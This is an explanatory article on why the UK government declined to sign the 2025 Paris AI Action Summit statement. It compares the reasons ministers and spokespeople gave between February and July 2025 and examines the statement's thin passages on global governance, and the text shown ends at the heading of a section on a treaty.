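# The UK government's stated national security reasons for not signing the Paris AI declaration

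## The Paris summit and the statement Britain did not sign

On 11 February 2025 the United Kingdom declined to sign the joint statement that closed the AI Action Summit, a two-day international meeting in Paris. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and every member of the European Union, but the United States also refused. A British government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the statement did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

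Britain's decision not to sign was bigger news than it would have been from most governments, because Britain had started this series of meetings only fifteen months earlier. Rishi Sunak was prime minister then, and his government championed AI safety.

The document's full name is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or the Paris Statement for short. Journalists also called it the Paris declaration, the leaders' declaration or the communiqué.

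### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Sunak hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI capabilities, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The talks dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The resulting Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks coordinated by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published less than two weeks before the Paris meeting.

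South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its declaration had only eleven signatories, including the European Union, and a number of AI companies made voluntary safety commitments there. The first two summits kept to risk and scientific cooperation on reducing it. Critics faulted both for leaving too many people out, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

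France, with India as co-chair, changed the size of the summit and most of its subject. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi presided over more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, and the title no longer included the word "safety". CSIS took the new word, "action", to mean the adoption of AI, and described Macron's message as one of optimism and opportunity. Macron also wanted investment, and announced pledges of more than €109 billion for France. According to CSIS, the summit's size suited that aim but made agreement on a text much harder to reach.

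Safety, the subject of the whole 2023 summit, was only part of the programme in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), from the week before the summit, lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Bletchley agenda fell under "trust". Britain, which had put safety on the agenda in 2023, no longer had a role in hosting. India hosted the next meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026.

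### The text

The Paris Statement sets out shared political aims and is not legally binding. The Élysée, the French president's office, released the English version on 11 February. It runs to about 800 words in six numbered paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. The statement lists six priorities: widening access to AI to reduce digital divides; ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration; encouraging uses of AI that benefit jobs and growth; making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"; and strengthening international cooperation on governance. Three other paragraphs cover governance, trust and safety, and the next scheduled events.

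The statement contains few practical measures, and signing it required little immediate action from governments. Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, computing power, audits and similar work. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and employment. Much of the rest records what participants had already discussed or what they thought important.

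The text was negotiated over several weeks, and EU documents record one part of the drafting in unusual detail. The Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, authorised the European Commission in December 2024 to negotiate. The Commission showed drafts to the member governments on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted what it called the final version on 4 February. The written vote closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

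The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated the next day, is nearly identical to the published text. The published version has a different sentence in the paragraph on governance, gives the number of countries and adds two footnotes. These papers concern the EU and do not show when the UK government first saw a draft. Still, 27 governments had already approved all but a few words of the text presented on 11 February.

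### How many signed

Published counts run from 57 to 61, and the Élysée's own paperwork is partly to blame.

Its first list has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, and the other 15 are organisations, ranging from the United Nations and the OECD to the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Cambodia is missing. Estonia appears twice, at 15 and 16, so the list names only 57 different countries, which is probably where the lowest figure comes from.

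A corrected list is attached to the copy of the text from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and to the Élysée's French version, the Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025). It removes the duplicate entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two of the fifteen organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. That makes 58 states and two regional bodies, or 60 signatories. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), a report from the afternoon of the 11th, gives the same breakdown. The BBC, which reported "60 countries", most likely counted the two bodies as countries.

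Neither the European Union nor the African Union Commission adds any states to the total. All 27 EU members are listed individually, and the EU is listed too because their governments voted for the European Commission to endorse the text on its behalf. The African Union Commission is an executive arm, and its signature did not make the African Union's member states signatories. Seven African states signed for themselves: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

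Sources differ on whether 61 is the number of countries that signed or the total number of signatories. Computer Weekly gave it as the number of countries, as did AL24 News in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), an Algerian report that attributed the figure to the Élysée. CSIS wrote of 61 "countries and regional blocs", which would mean 59 states if the blocs are the same two bodies. On 13 February, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) listed 61 countries plus the two bodies, for a total of 63 signatories.

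Late signatures could explain the rise. On the day, the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). If three did, their names are on neither copy of the corrected list. Fifty-eight is the better figure to use because each of those states can be checked by name.

Five members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States did not. They were also the only members not to sign in the Five Eyes, their intelligence-sharing partnership with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Whatever national security problem Britain saw in the text, three of its closest intelligence partners did not consider it a reason not to sign. China's signature surprised some observers, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*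 (Hallam, 2025).

### Who acted for Britain

Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister since July 2024, did not attend the summit, eWeek reported. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), did. DSIT is in charge of AI policy, and Feryal Clark was its junior minister for AI. A minister can sign a statement of this kind, so Starmer's absence does not in itself explain why Britain did not sign.

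Much of the public explanation came from government spokespeople, including those at Number 10 (the prime minister's office), rather than from Kyle or Clark. These spokespeople usually brief journalists without being named. Their statements carry the government's authority, but they tend to be short, and nobody can question an unnamed official about them afterwards.

In 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the declaration, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

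### What refusing a non-binding statement means

Britain's decision not to sign had no legal effect. Signing would not have created any obligations or required a vote in Parliament. The government remained free to pursue all six of the statement's priorities, and could even have worked towards them with the signatories, since the statement has no members, secretariat or budget of its own.

Signing the statement also did not automatically admit a country to the projects it described. The nine founders of the public interest platform were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The other 49 states on the list signed without being founders. Britain did support another initiative from the summit, a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI that France led with two UN agencies, as Climate Action noted. So Britain refused to sign one document but did not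 walk out of the summit.

Signing did carry political meaning, because a state that signed was publicly endorsing the whole text. The published lists of signatories include no reservations about particular passages, so a government that liked most of the wording but not all of it had to either endorse everything or stay off the list. Its absence cannot show which passage, if any, decided the matter, since a state may also stay off a list because of who else is on it or who is not.

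The weakness of the text makes Britain's decision more puzzling, and it can be interpreted in two ways. One is that signing a vague statement with no duties attached commits a government to almost nothing, so a government that refuses must have a weightier reason than vagueness. The other is that endorsements lose their value when governments endorse texts that settle nothing, and that Britain, given its record in this field, had more to lose by doing so than most countries. The first interpretation casts doubt on the official explanation and the second gives it some credit, but Britain's refusal is consistent with both.

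The United States also refused to sign, which makes Britain's decision harder to interpret. Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation, and press headlines grouped the two refusals together. The list of signatories does not show whether the two governments shared a motive, but CSIS judged that they had "very different reasons".

Britain's position was not final for a few hours on 11 February. Starmer's spokesperson said that day that discussions were ongoing, Reuters reported, and the Élysée was still open to late signatories. The corrected list of signatories includes Cambodia but not the United Kingdom.

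## What the government said between February and July 2025

Ministers and government spokespeople explained Britain's refusal about a dozen times between 11 February and 24 July 2025, mostly in a sentence or two. The best-known explanation, which used the phrases "practical clarity" and "harder questions", dates from the afternoon of the refusal, and a minister repeated it almost word for word five months later. In between, other ministers described the problem differently, and members of both Houses of Parliament tried to find out which parts of the Paris Statement Britain had objected to.

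Two ministerial statements from just before the refusal gave no sign of it. In the UK Government's *FST letter on AI governance*, written after 13 January, the government said it was committed to international cooperation on governing AI and that its new AI plan would keep Britain a global leader in governance and safety. On 10 February, during the summit, Lord Vallance of Balham, a minister of state at DSIT, answered a question in the House of Lords about AI legislation. He told peers that the Paris meeting was discussing many of the same issues, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. He did not warn that Britain might not sign, although the EU's member governments had approved a nearly final text four days earlier.

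### 11 February: five explanations in one day

Before the summit ended, the prime minister's official spokesman told reporters at Westminster that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interests". The quotation comes from LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025), a Press Association story published at 13:54. The spokesman would not comment on "live" discussions in Paris, but said that the government had worked with the French throughout and that France remained one of its closest partners on AI.

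An early version of the BBC report also quotes Downing Street as saying that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration". The BBC noted that Downing Street did not say which parts.

Any government can say that it signs only what is in the national interest, and the phrase does not explain how this text failed that test. The remark about "all parts" is more informative because it implies that Britain accepted some of the text but could not agree with its partners on the rest. On that reading, Britain refused to sign because negotiations failed, not because it rejected the whole effort.

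Within three hours the government had a fuller statement, which the Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025) quotes at length. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration, was still working closely with its international partners, and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. But the spokesperson said the declaration did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

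The BBC and the Guardian attributed these words to a government spokesperson, the Press Association to Number 10, and the German broadcaster DW to a spokesman for Starmer. The wording hardly varies, so several press officers were most likely working from one agreed text. None of these reports attributed the words to a named minister.

On this account, both of Britain's objections were to omissions from the Paris Statement, and it had no complaint about the rest of the text. Britain wanted more detail on how states would govern AI together, and more on national security. In the second objection, the government described AI as a challenge to national security. It did not suggest that signing would have exposed British secrets or restricted British defence work.

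By 16:54 a Number 10 spokesman had given a different explanation. He said Britain did not sign because the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), another Press Association story. He described the government's aim as "ensuring the balance between opportunity and security".

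The spokesman's words are compatible with the statement about practical clarity, because a text can fail to reflect a policy by leaving something out. They would also fit a text that included something the government opposed. He did not say which way the balance was wrong. Britain may have thought the text gave too little weight to opportunity, and so was too cautious about AI, or too little weight to security, and so was not cautious enough. The Guardian paraphrased the government's two objections as a complaint that the text had not gone far enough, but the word "opportunity" means the complaint could also have been that it went too far.

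Reporters also asked about the United States and France. "This isn't about the US," the Number 10 spokesman said. Starmer's spokesperson said Britain was "not aware of the US reasons or position", the Guardian reported, and an unnamed government source rejected the idea that Britain was trying to curry favour with Washington. Asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, the spokesman replied "No", LBC reported, then changed the subject, saying Britain had always been clear about the need to ensure that "safety is baked into AI from the outset". In later explanations of the refusal, ministers talked about security and did not use the word "safety".

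The last explanation of the day came from Feryal Clark, the AI minister. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025), an MLex report timed at 19:36, quoted her as saying that "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". This was the first explanation from a named minister, and the plainest statement that Britain disagreed with something in the text rather than finding it incomplete. Her wording was mild, given that the disagreement kept Britain from signing a declaration that most of its closest allies signed.

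### 12 February: Sky News and the House of Commons

The next morning Alex Norris, a communities minister with no responsibility for AI, spoke for the government. A Sky News interviewer asked him whether Britain had decided to side with the new American administration. "That's not how we make decisions," Norris replied, and said ministers had done "what's best for the British people" (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 2025).

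Norris said Britain had "asserted our view" at the summit, but he did not say what that view was. Responding to a criticism of Starmer for staying away, he said that the government speaks with one voice and that Britain's message is the same whoever attends. His wish to "get to the right place with our neighbours" could have meant that talks would continue, or could equally have been a courtesy. No later explanation mentions further talks on the text.

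Peter Kyle had returned from Paris by then, and late that morning he took questions in the House of Commons with the rest of his department. The official record, Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025), includes three questions to him about the summit, from the Labour MP Chi Onwurah and the Conservatives David Reed and Harriet Cross. The copy on Parallel Parliament (2025) confirms this.

Onwurah's question mattered most because she chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises Kyle's department. She also belonged to the governing party, so he could not easily dismiss her as an opponent. She said many people might be concerned by the failure to sign a text meant to make AI open, safe and trustworthy. She added that a spokesperson had mentioned concerns about global governance and national security, and asked Kyle to elaborate.

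Kyle first listed four other initiatives that Britain had joined or signed that week. He then said that the government would always put the national interest and national security first. He called national security "an issue that we wanted to raise at the summit" and said that it had "prevented us from signing the overall agreement" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

This is the strongest official statement of the security explanation. Unlike the previous day's press statement, it came from a named cabinet minister speaking in Parliament. It presents national security as the reason Britain did not sign, whereas the press statement had listed it as the second of two shortcomings. It also leaves out global governance, although Onwurah had asked about that too.

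The phrase "wanted to raise" is also new, and it is ambiguous. Kyle may have meant that Britain raised national security but the other governments would not put enough about it in the text, or that Britain never got the chance to raise it because of the agenda, which France controlled. He did not say what Britain had wanted to raise, so he gave Onwurah a firmer version of the reason she had quoted to him but none of the detail she had asked for.

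Reed, the MP for Exmouth and Exeter East, asked Kyle to explain "the dissonance in the Government's approach" to Europe. Starmer had just held talks with the EU on a defence and security partnership, and Reed assumed AI had been a key theme, but Britain had declined to join EU countries in signing the Paris text.

The question was a good one, since a government that cites security as its reason for not joining its neighbours might be expected to explain how that fits with a security partnership with them. Kyle did not answer it. He congratulated Macron on the summit and said that the government had engaged fully with most of what the countries had negotiated. "In a few areas, we will put Britain's interests first," he added. He then said that a couple of other countries had not signed and that Reed had not criticised them.

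Minutes after telling Onwurah that national security had prevented Britain from signing, Kyle told Reed about "a few areas" and did not mention security. The two answers are compatible, because national security could have been one of those areas or a concern in all of them. But "a few areas" is closer to what Clark had told MLex the evening before. If Kyle meant it literally, Britain had more than one objection.

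Cross, the MP for Gordon and Buchan, asked whether Starmer's failure to attend what she called the "AI safety summit" was a clear sign that Britain would be an AI taker. The prime minister had said a month earlier that countries would be either AI makers or AI takers. Kyle replied by listing what Starmer had done for AI at home, including the AI Opportunities Action Plan and £30 billion of investment in digital and AI infrastructure, but did not explain why Starmer had stayed away. The nearest thing to an official answer is Norris's remark that the message is the same whoever delivers it, which is about whether the absence mattered and does not explain it.

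Earlier in the session, an MP had invited Kyle to make a statement about his department's work. Kyle said that he had just got back from Paris and that the companies he met there were excited about Britain's plans, but he did not mention the refusal to sign the declaration.

Starmer took Prime Minister's Questions straight afterwards. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, spent all her questions on an immigration case and the conduct of the attorney general. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about American tariffs and Ukraine. Neither asked Starmer about the decision not to sign the declaration, which had been in the headlines for less than a day. His spokespeople's statements are the closest thing to his own account of it.

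By that evening the government was using its original statement again. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, a Sky News article (Carroll, 2025), quoted a spokesperson on the lack of practical clarity and the harder questions around national security. Carroll asked what Britain thought everyone else was missing, and went to an outside researcher for a list of dangers, which the government had not provided.

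### Two written answers

DSIT also answered two written parliamentary questions about the refusal, and the answers do not match. Departments have time to prepare written answers, so these usually reflect a settled position better than remarks made on the spot.

A member of the House of Lords submitted the first question on 12 February, asking for the government's assessment of the Paris declaration and whether ministers intended to suggest any amendments to it. Vallance replied on 26 February, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page. He said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team, agreed with much of the declaration, and would be an eager participant in future summits. To explain why Britain had not signed, he used the press statement of 11 February, changing only "didn't" to "did not" in the key sentence.

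Vallance did not respond to the part about amendments. That part was slightly awkward, because the signatories had already issued the text and there was no obvious procedure for changing it. Still, he could have said whether Britain had proposed amendments before the summit, or what changes would have made the text acceptable. The government had complained that the text lacked clarity, so one would normally expect it to be able to describe what a clearer one would contain.

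On the day Vallance answered, an MP submitted a question about the effect of the refusal on Britain's international reputation. Clark replied on 7 March, on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page. She did not assess Britain's reputation, but listed forums where Britain was still discussing AI, including the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. She also gave the most informative account of the refusal that the government has published.

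Clark wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that reflected its "commitment to balance opportunity with security", but that unfortunately the government was "not able to reach agreement on all parts of the declaration". This was the first time a minister had said in writing that Britain had sought particular wording in the document and had not got everything it wanted. The answer also connects two of the remarks from 11 February that had seemed separate, since the balance of opportunity and security was the subject of the wording Britain sought, and "all parts" referred to the outcome of the talks.

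Clark did not say who the other negotiators were, or whether they had rejected British proposals or insisted on passages that Britain wanted to remove. She said only that negotiators had failed to agree on parts of the text, so some British wording may have survived in the published version. She also did not mention global governance or national security, the only two reasons her department had given nine days earlier.

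The two answers would be consistent if Britain proposed language on security, its partners accepted too little of it, and the government then described the result as a text that did not sufficiently address the subject. Clark would then have been describing the negotiation and Vallance its outcome. This reading is plausible and fits Kyle's statement that Britain had wanted to raise national security, but it depends on British proposals that no minister has described.

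### Baroness Kramer's question and the missing letter

The refusal came up again in the House of Lords on 29 April, during questions about whether the government would introduce a general law on AI. Vallance had told peers that a consultation would begin later in the year (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked how anyone could be confident after the refusal that a future AI bill would require the technology to be open, inclusive, transparent and safe, as the declaration had put it. He pointed out that Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul text, and asked whether the government was "now going backwards".

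"Most certainly not," Vallance answered. He cited AISI as evidence, saying it had driven much of this work around the world, was linked to similar bodies elsewhere, and published its methods. He was defending Britain's record in testing AI models, but he did not explain why a country with that record would refuse to endorse a list of qualities that its own institute was presumably working towards.

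Later in the same session Baroness Kramer, another Liberal Democrat, asked why Britain had not signed and "which words the Government wanted removing" to make the declaration acceptable. Vallance said he was very happy to write to her with "the precise details", then went back to discussing AISI's standing in the world.

Kramer's question tested the official explanation in a way that Onwurah's had not. If the press statement was complete, the accurate answer was that Britain wanted words added on governance and national security, and none removed. Vallance had given the Lords that explanation in writing two months earlier and could have repeated it, but he offered details instead.

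Vallance's offer to write may have been routine, since ministers in the Lords answer questions on a very wide range of subjects and often promise to write when they do not have a brief in front of them. Or he may have known or assumed that DSIT had a list of the disputed passages. Clark's answer of 7 March makes such a list likely, because officials who failed to agree on parts of the text would know which parts.

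Searches found no copy of Vallance's letter. He may have sent one that neither he nor Kramer made public, so its absence does not prove that he broke his promise. Kramer does not seem to have pressed him on it in the chamber. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025) still listed only the April exchange in March 2026. The letter would matter more than the other explanations because it is the only one in which a minister promised to discuss the wording.

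### The Earl of Effingham's question and a letter that did arrive

The last known exchange began on 7 July, during a Lords discussion of AI and the news media. The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, listed France, China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada among the signatories and asked why the government had refused to join them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page on the debate.

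Baroness Twycross, the Minister for Gambling and Heritage, answered for the government. She worked in the culture department, not DSIT. She said the government wanted AI to work for everyone and that its work so far had been about protecting existing rights. Her answer suited a debate about the media but had no clear connection to the Paris Statement. She too promised to write.

Twycross (2025) sent her letter on 24 July, seventeen days later, and said she would place a copy in the Libraries of both Houses, which is how such letters usually become public. She explained the refusal with the same sentence about practical clarity and harder questions that Vallance had signed in February. She also mentioned the agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, as the government had on 11 February. She said that security remained "a vital part of AI's future" and that the government looked forward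 to continued discussions about it.

The new material in the letter was Twycross's statement that the government still intended to introduce an AI law, and that any such law had to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". None of the other explanations came closer to describing what Britain wanted from other governments. The phrase suggests that the government wanted an international approach centred on security, but Twycross did not say that Britain had proposed one in Paris.

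Twycross's letter gave Effingham the February press statement, although Effingham's question was nearly the same as the first half of Kramer's. If DSIT had by then prepared the precise details for Kramer, Twycross's officials could have asked for them. Either no fuller explanation existed in a form that departments could share, or the government preferred not to share it.

### What stayed the same, what changed and what nobody specified

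| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Place | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February, by 13:54 | Prime minister's official spokesman | Briefing at Westminster | Britain signs only what is in its "national interests" |
| 11 February | Downing Street | Comment in an early BBC report | Britain could not "agree all parts" |
| 11 February, by 16:54 | Government spokesperson | Press statement | Too little "practical clarity" on global governance; "harder questions" on national security not sufficiently addressed |
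| 11 February, by 16:54 | Number 10 spokesman | Remarks to reporters | Text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" |
| 11 February, by 19:36 | Feryal Clark | Remark in an MLex report | "Areas" that Britain "didn't quite agree with" |
| 12 February | Alex Norris | Sky News | "What's best for the British people" |
| 12 February | Peter Kyle | Commons, to Chi Onwurah | National security "prevented us from signing" |
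| 12 February | Peter Kyle | Commons, to David Reed | Britain's interests come first "in a few areas" |
| 12 February | Government spokesperson | Sky News article | Governance and national security, as in the press statement |
| 26 February | Lord Vallance | Written answer, Lords | Governance and national security, as in the press statement |
| 7 March | Feryal Clark | Written answer, Commons | No agreement on all parts, after Britain sought text balancing opportunity and security |
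| 29 April | Lord Vallance | Lords, to Baroness Kramer | None; promised "precise details" in writing |
| 7 July | Baroness Twycross | Lords, to the Earl of Effingham | None; promised to write |
| 24 July | Baroness Twycross | Letter to the Earl of Effingham | Governance and national security, as in the press statement |

The government never withdrew the two reasons it gave on the afternoon of 11 February, and it never added a third to the sentence that contained them. It also kept saying that it agreed with much of the declaration. This consistency is weak evidence about motive, because governments draft agreed lines for different departments to repeat, and a culture minister's letter in July was bound to rely on what DSIT had already published. The consistency does show that the government settled on its wording within hours and saw no need to improve it when Parliament asked for more.

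Ministers were less consistent when speaking in their own words, most clearly about global governance. The press statement lists it first, but Kyle left it out when Onwurah asked about it by name, and Clark mentioned it in neither of her explanations. That reason appears only in prepared wording. National security has better support, because Kyle chose to stress it in the Commons. Spokespeople and ministers relied heavily on the national interest on 11 and 12 February, but the written answers and Twycross's letter that followed did not mention it.

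The larger shift was from Britain objecting to gaps in the declaration, in the press statement, to Britain objecting to parts of the text itself, in Clark's remark to MLex and Kyle's "few areas". Clark's written answer could support either account. The difference matters for judging the official explanation, because readers can check the published declaration for gaps but cannot identify the passages Britain opposed unless someone names them.

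Ministers did not identify any sentence of the Paris Statement that they wanted changed, or publish any wording that Britain had proposed. They did not list the "harder questions", or say what practical clarity on governance would have required. The government may have wanted to keep diplomatic drafts confidential, as governments often do, and it may have been unwilling to discuss security concerns in public. No minister gave either reason, though, and Vallance's offer to Kramer suggests that he, at least, saw no obstacle to disclosing the details. The government also did not say who made the decision, on what day, or whether Britain would have signed if the other countries had accepted its text.

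## The objection that the text was unclear on global governance

The Paris Statement deals with global governance in paragraph 4 and in parts of paragraphs 3 and 6. The signatories give no institution a task, a deadline or a power in these passages, so the government's first reason for not signing, that the text was unclear on global governance, is accurate on its face. It is harder to tell what the government meant by "practical clarity", and whether the lack of it was enough to keep Britain from signing.

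### The governance passages

In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, paragraph 3 begins by listing nine efforts already under way: the UN General Assembly's resolutions, the UN's Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the African Union's AI strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. The signatories acknowledge all nine but do not say which should lead on which issues.

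The last of the six priorities in the same paragraph is "Reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance". This is close to circular, since governments can hardly coordinate without cooperating. The three projects listed under the words "To deliver on these priorities" concern public interest AI, energy and jobs, and none of them delivers anything on governance.

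In paragraph 4, the signatories recognise the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues", meaning talks that include companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as governments. They call for a "global reflection" on a long list of subjects, from safety and human rights law to linguistic diversity and intellectual property, but do not say who would host it, when it would end or what it would produce. They also take note of discussions in other international forums, without naming any.

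Only the fourth sentence contains commitments. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and to align existing efforts to avoid duplication. But the UN's members had already made the first commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. No specific person or organisation is responsible for the second. The sentence also refers to "participants", who at this summit included companies and charities, although only governments can set up a UN body.

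Paragraph 6 lists the next "milestones": a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the AI for Good Global Summit. It leaves out the summit that India was to host next in the series Britain had started at Bletchley Park. The list therefore does not show where the work of the first two summits would continue.

### How the passage became so thin

The organisers had aimed for more than the declaration achieved. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the goal as a consensus on "the global governance framework" for AI. The organisers planned to survey and coordinate existing institutions rather than create a single new one.

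A working group spent seven months on global AI governance. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover and looked for gaps and overlaps. Singh and Verdier say "governance" did not always mean regulation and could include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards.

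The co-chairs called the group's exchanges on making national standards and policies work together "inconclusive". They thought the variety of issues required a designed system of governance, but conceded that the group had not properly debated the question. The group also compiled a review of what each organisation was doing, based on the organisations' own descriptions. The co-chairs could not verify those descriptions, so they did not publish the review and left it to the group's members and to the diplomats implementing the Global Digital Compact.

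The two officials responsible for the subject acknowledged that governments had not settled how the parts of global AI governance should fit together, which is the best evidence that the British objection had substance.

One draft of the AI Action Summit text, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, mentions this work: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The published version instead has the sentence taking note of other forums, which already appears in a draft dated 30 January that the newsletter Transformer printed in full in *Leaked*. The organisers may have added the mapping sentence and then removed it, or two versions may have been circulating at once. Nothing connects the change to Britain, and neither sentence would have assigned anyone a task.

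If Britain's complaint was about the details of the panel and the dialogue, the declaration could not have supplied them, because diplomats at the UN had not yet agreed how the two bodies would work. The General Assembly settled this on 26 August 2025, six and a half months after the summit, in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states entitled to a seat.

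### What "practical clarity" could have meant

No minister defined the phrase, so each of the following readings is an inference. They differ a good deal in how much supports them.

The plainest reading of the objection is that Britain wanted the statement to specify more of the mechanism, including who would do what and by when. The text supports this reading, as do comments from people who had no reason to defend the government. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of AISI, told Transformer before the summit that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for the London defence think tank RUSI in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, called the leaked text vague and found no firm commitments in it. The Law Gazette understood the British position to be that the statement was "too wishy-washy". However, this reading rests on the quality of the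 text and not on anything Britain is known to have asked for, and a government that wanted a mechanism would presumably have had one in mind.

Britain may instead have objected to the number of forums. Paragraphs 3, 4 and 6 together name more than a dozen bodies, processes and events, and the text calls for avoiding duplication without dividing the work among them. Overlap was already a familiar complaint. In CEPA's *UN attempts AI power grab* (2024), Fiona Alexander, a former American official, wrote, "Everybody, it seems, wants to govern AI." Britain had also worked with the OECD on a tool that would define the terms used in different governance frameworks and map how they relate, according to the UK Government's *UK statement at WTO AI conference*.

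But Britain had itself added another forum by founding the summit series, and it kept using most of the forums on the list. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister at DSIT, named the summits, the G7, the UN and the partnerships between national AI institutes as the channels for British policy, according to the parliamentary record reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The text also promised to avoid duplication, which gave a country worried about duplication some reason to like it. This reading is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

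A third possibility is that the UK thought the declaration gave the UN too large a role. The only commitment in paragraph 4 concerns two UN bodies, and some Western governments had been uneasy about them. Alexander reported that the United States, Europe, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Japan had objected to a draft of the Global Digital Compact in the summer of 2024, partly because of its proposals on AI. In its submission on the compact, the UK Government argued that the digital economy's cross-border nature "challenges state-centric governance models".

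There are good reasons to doubt that this explains the refusal. Of the countries Alexander named, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Japan all signed the Paris Statement, as did the European Union, so governments could have reservations about the UN and still sign. In the Times report that RUSI's article cites, the government that wanted no mention of the UN was the American one. Less than eight weeks before the summit, Britain's deputy representative at the UN, James Kariuki, counted the compact as "significant progress" in international collaboration in his December 2024 speech *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. He also noted that the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one led by the United States and one by China.

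Britain did not turn against the UN process afterwards. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the Assembly's resolution of August 2025 also passed by consensus, so neither Britain nor any other member forced a vote. A month later David Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, told the Security Council as deputy prime minister that governments should act together on AI at the UN. But Kariuki and Lammy were both addressing the Security Council, where Britain has a permanent seat and a veto, so their speeches do not necessarily show enthusiasm for UN bodies in which Britain is one of 193 members. Lammy praised AISI and the International AI Safety Report but did not mention the new panel or dialogue.

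Finally, the phrase may have been a polite way of saying that Britain disagreed with the text. The evidence for this comes from the government's conduct rather than the document. Ministers left out the objection about global governance whenever they spoke in their own words, and Feryal Clark twice described a failure to agree. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green guessed that the refusal was partly due to Britain's existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. But they also found that the text left room for countries to regulate differently, and nothing in the governance passages would have obliged Britain to copy the EU's approach.

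The text best supports the explanation that the declaration lacked a mechanism for global governance, but the government's behaviour suggests some further disagreement. Both could be true, as a press office looking for an inoffensive reason would naturally choose one that readers could confirm.

### The treaty Britain signed and has not ratified

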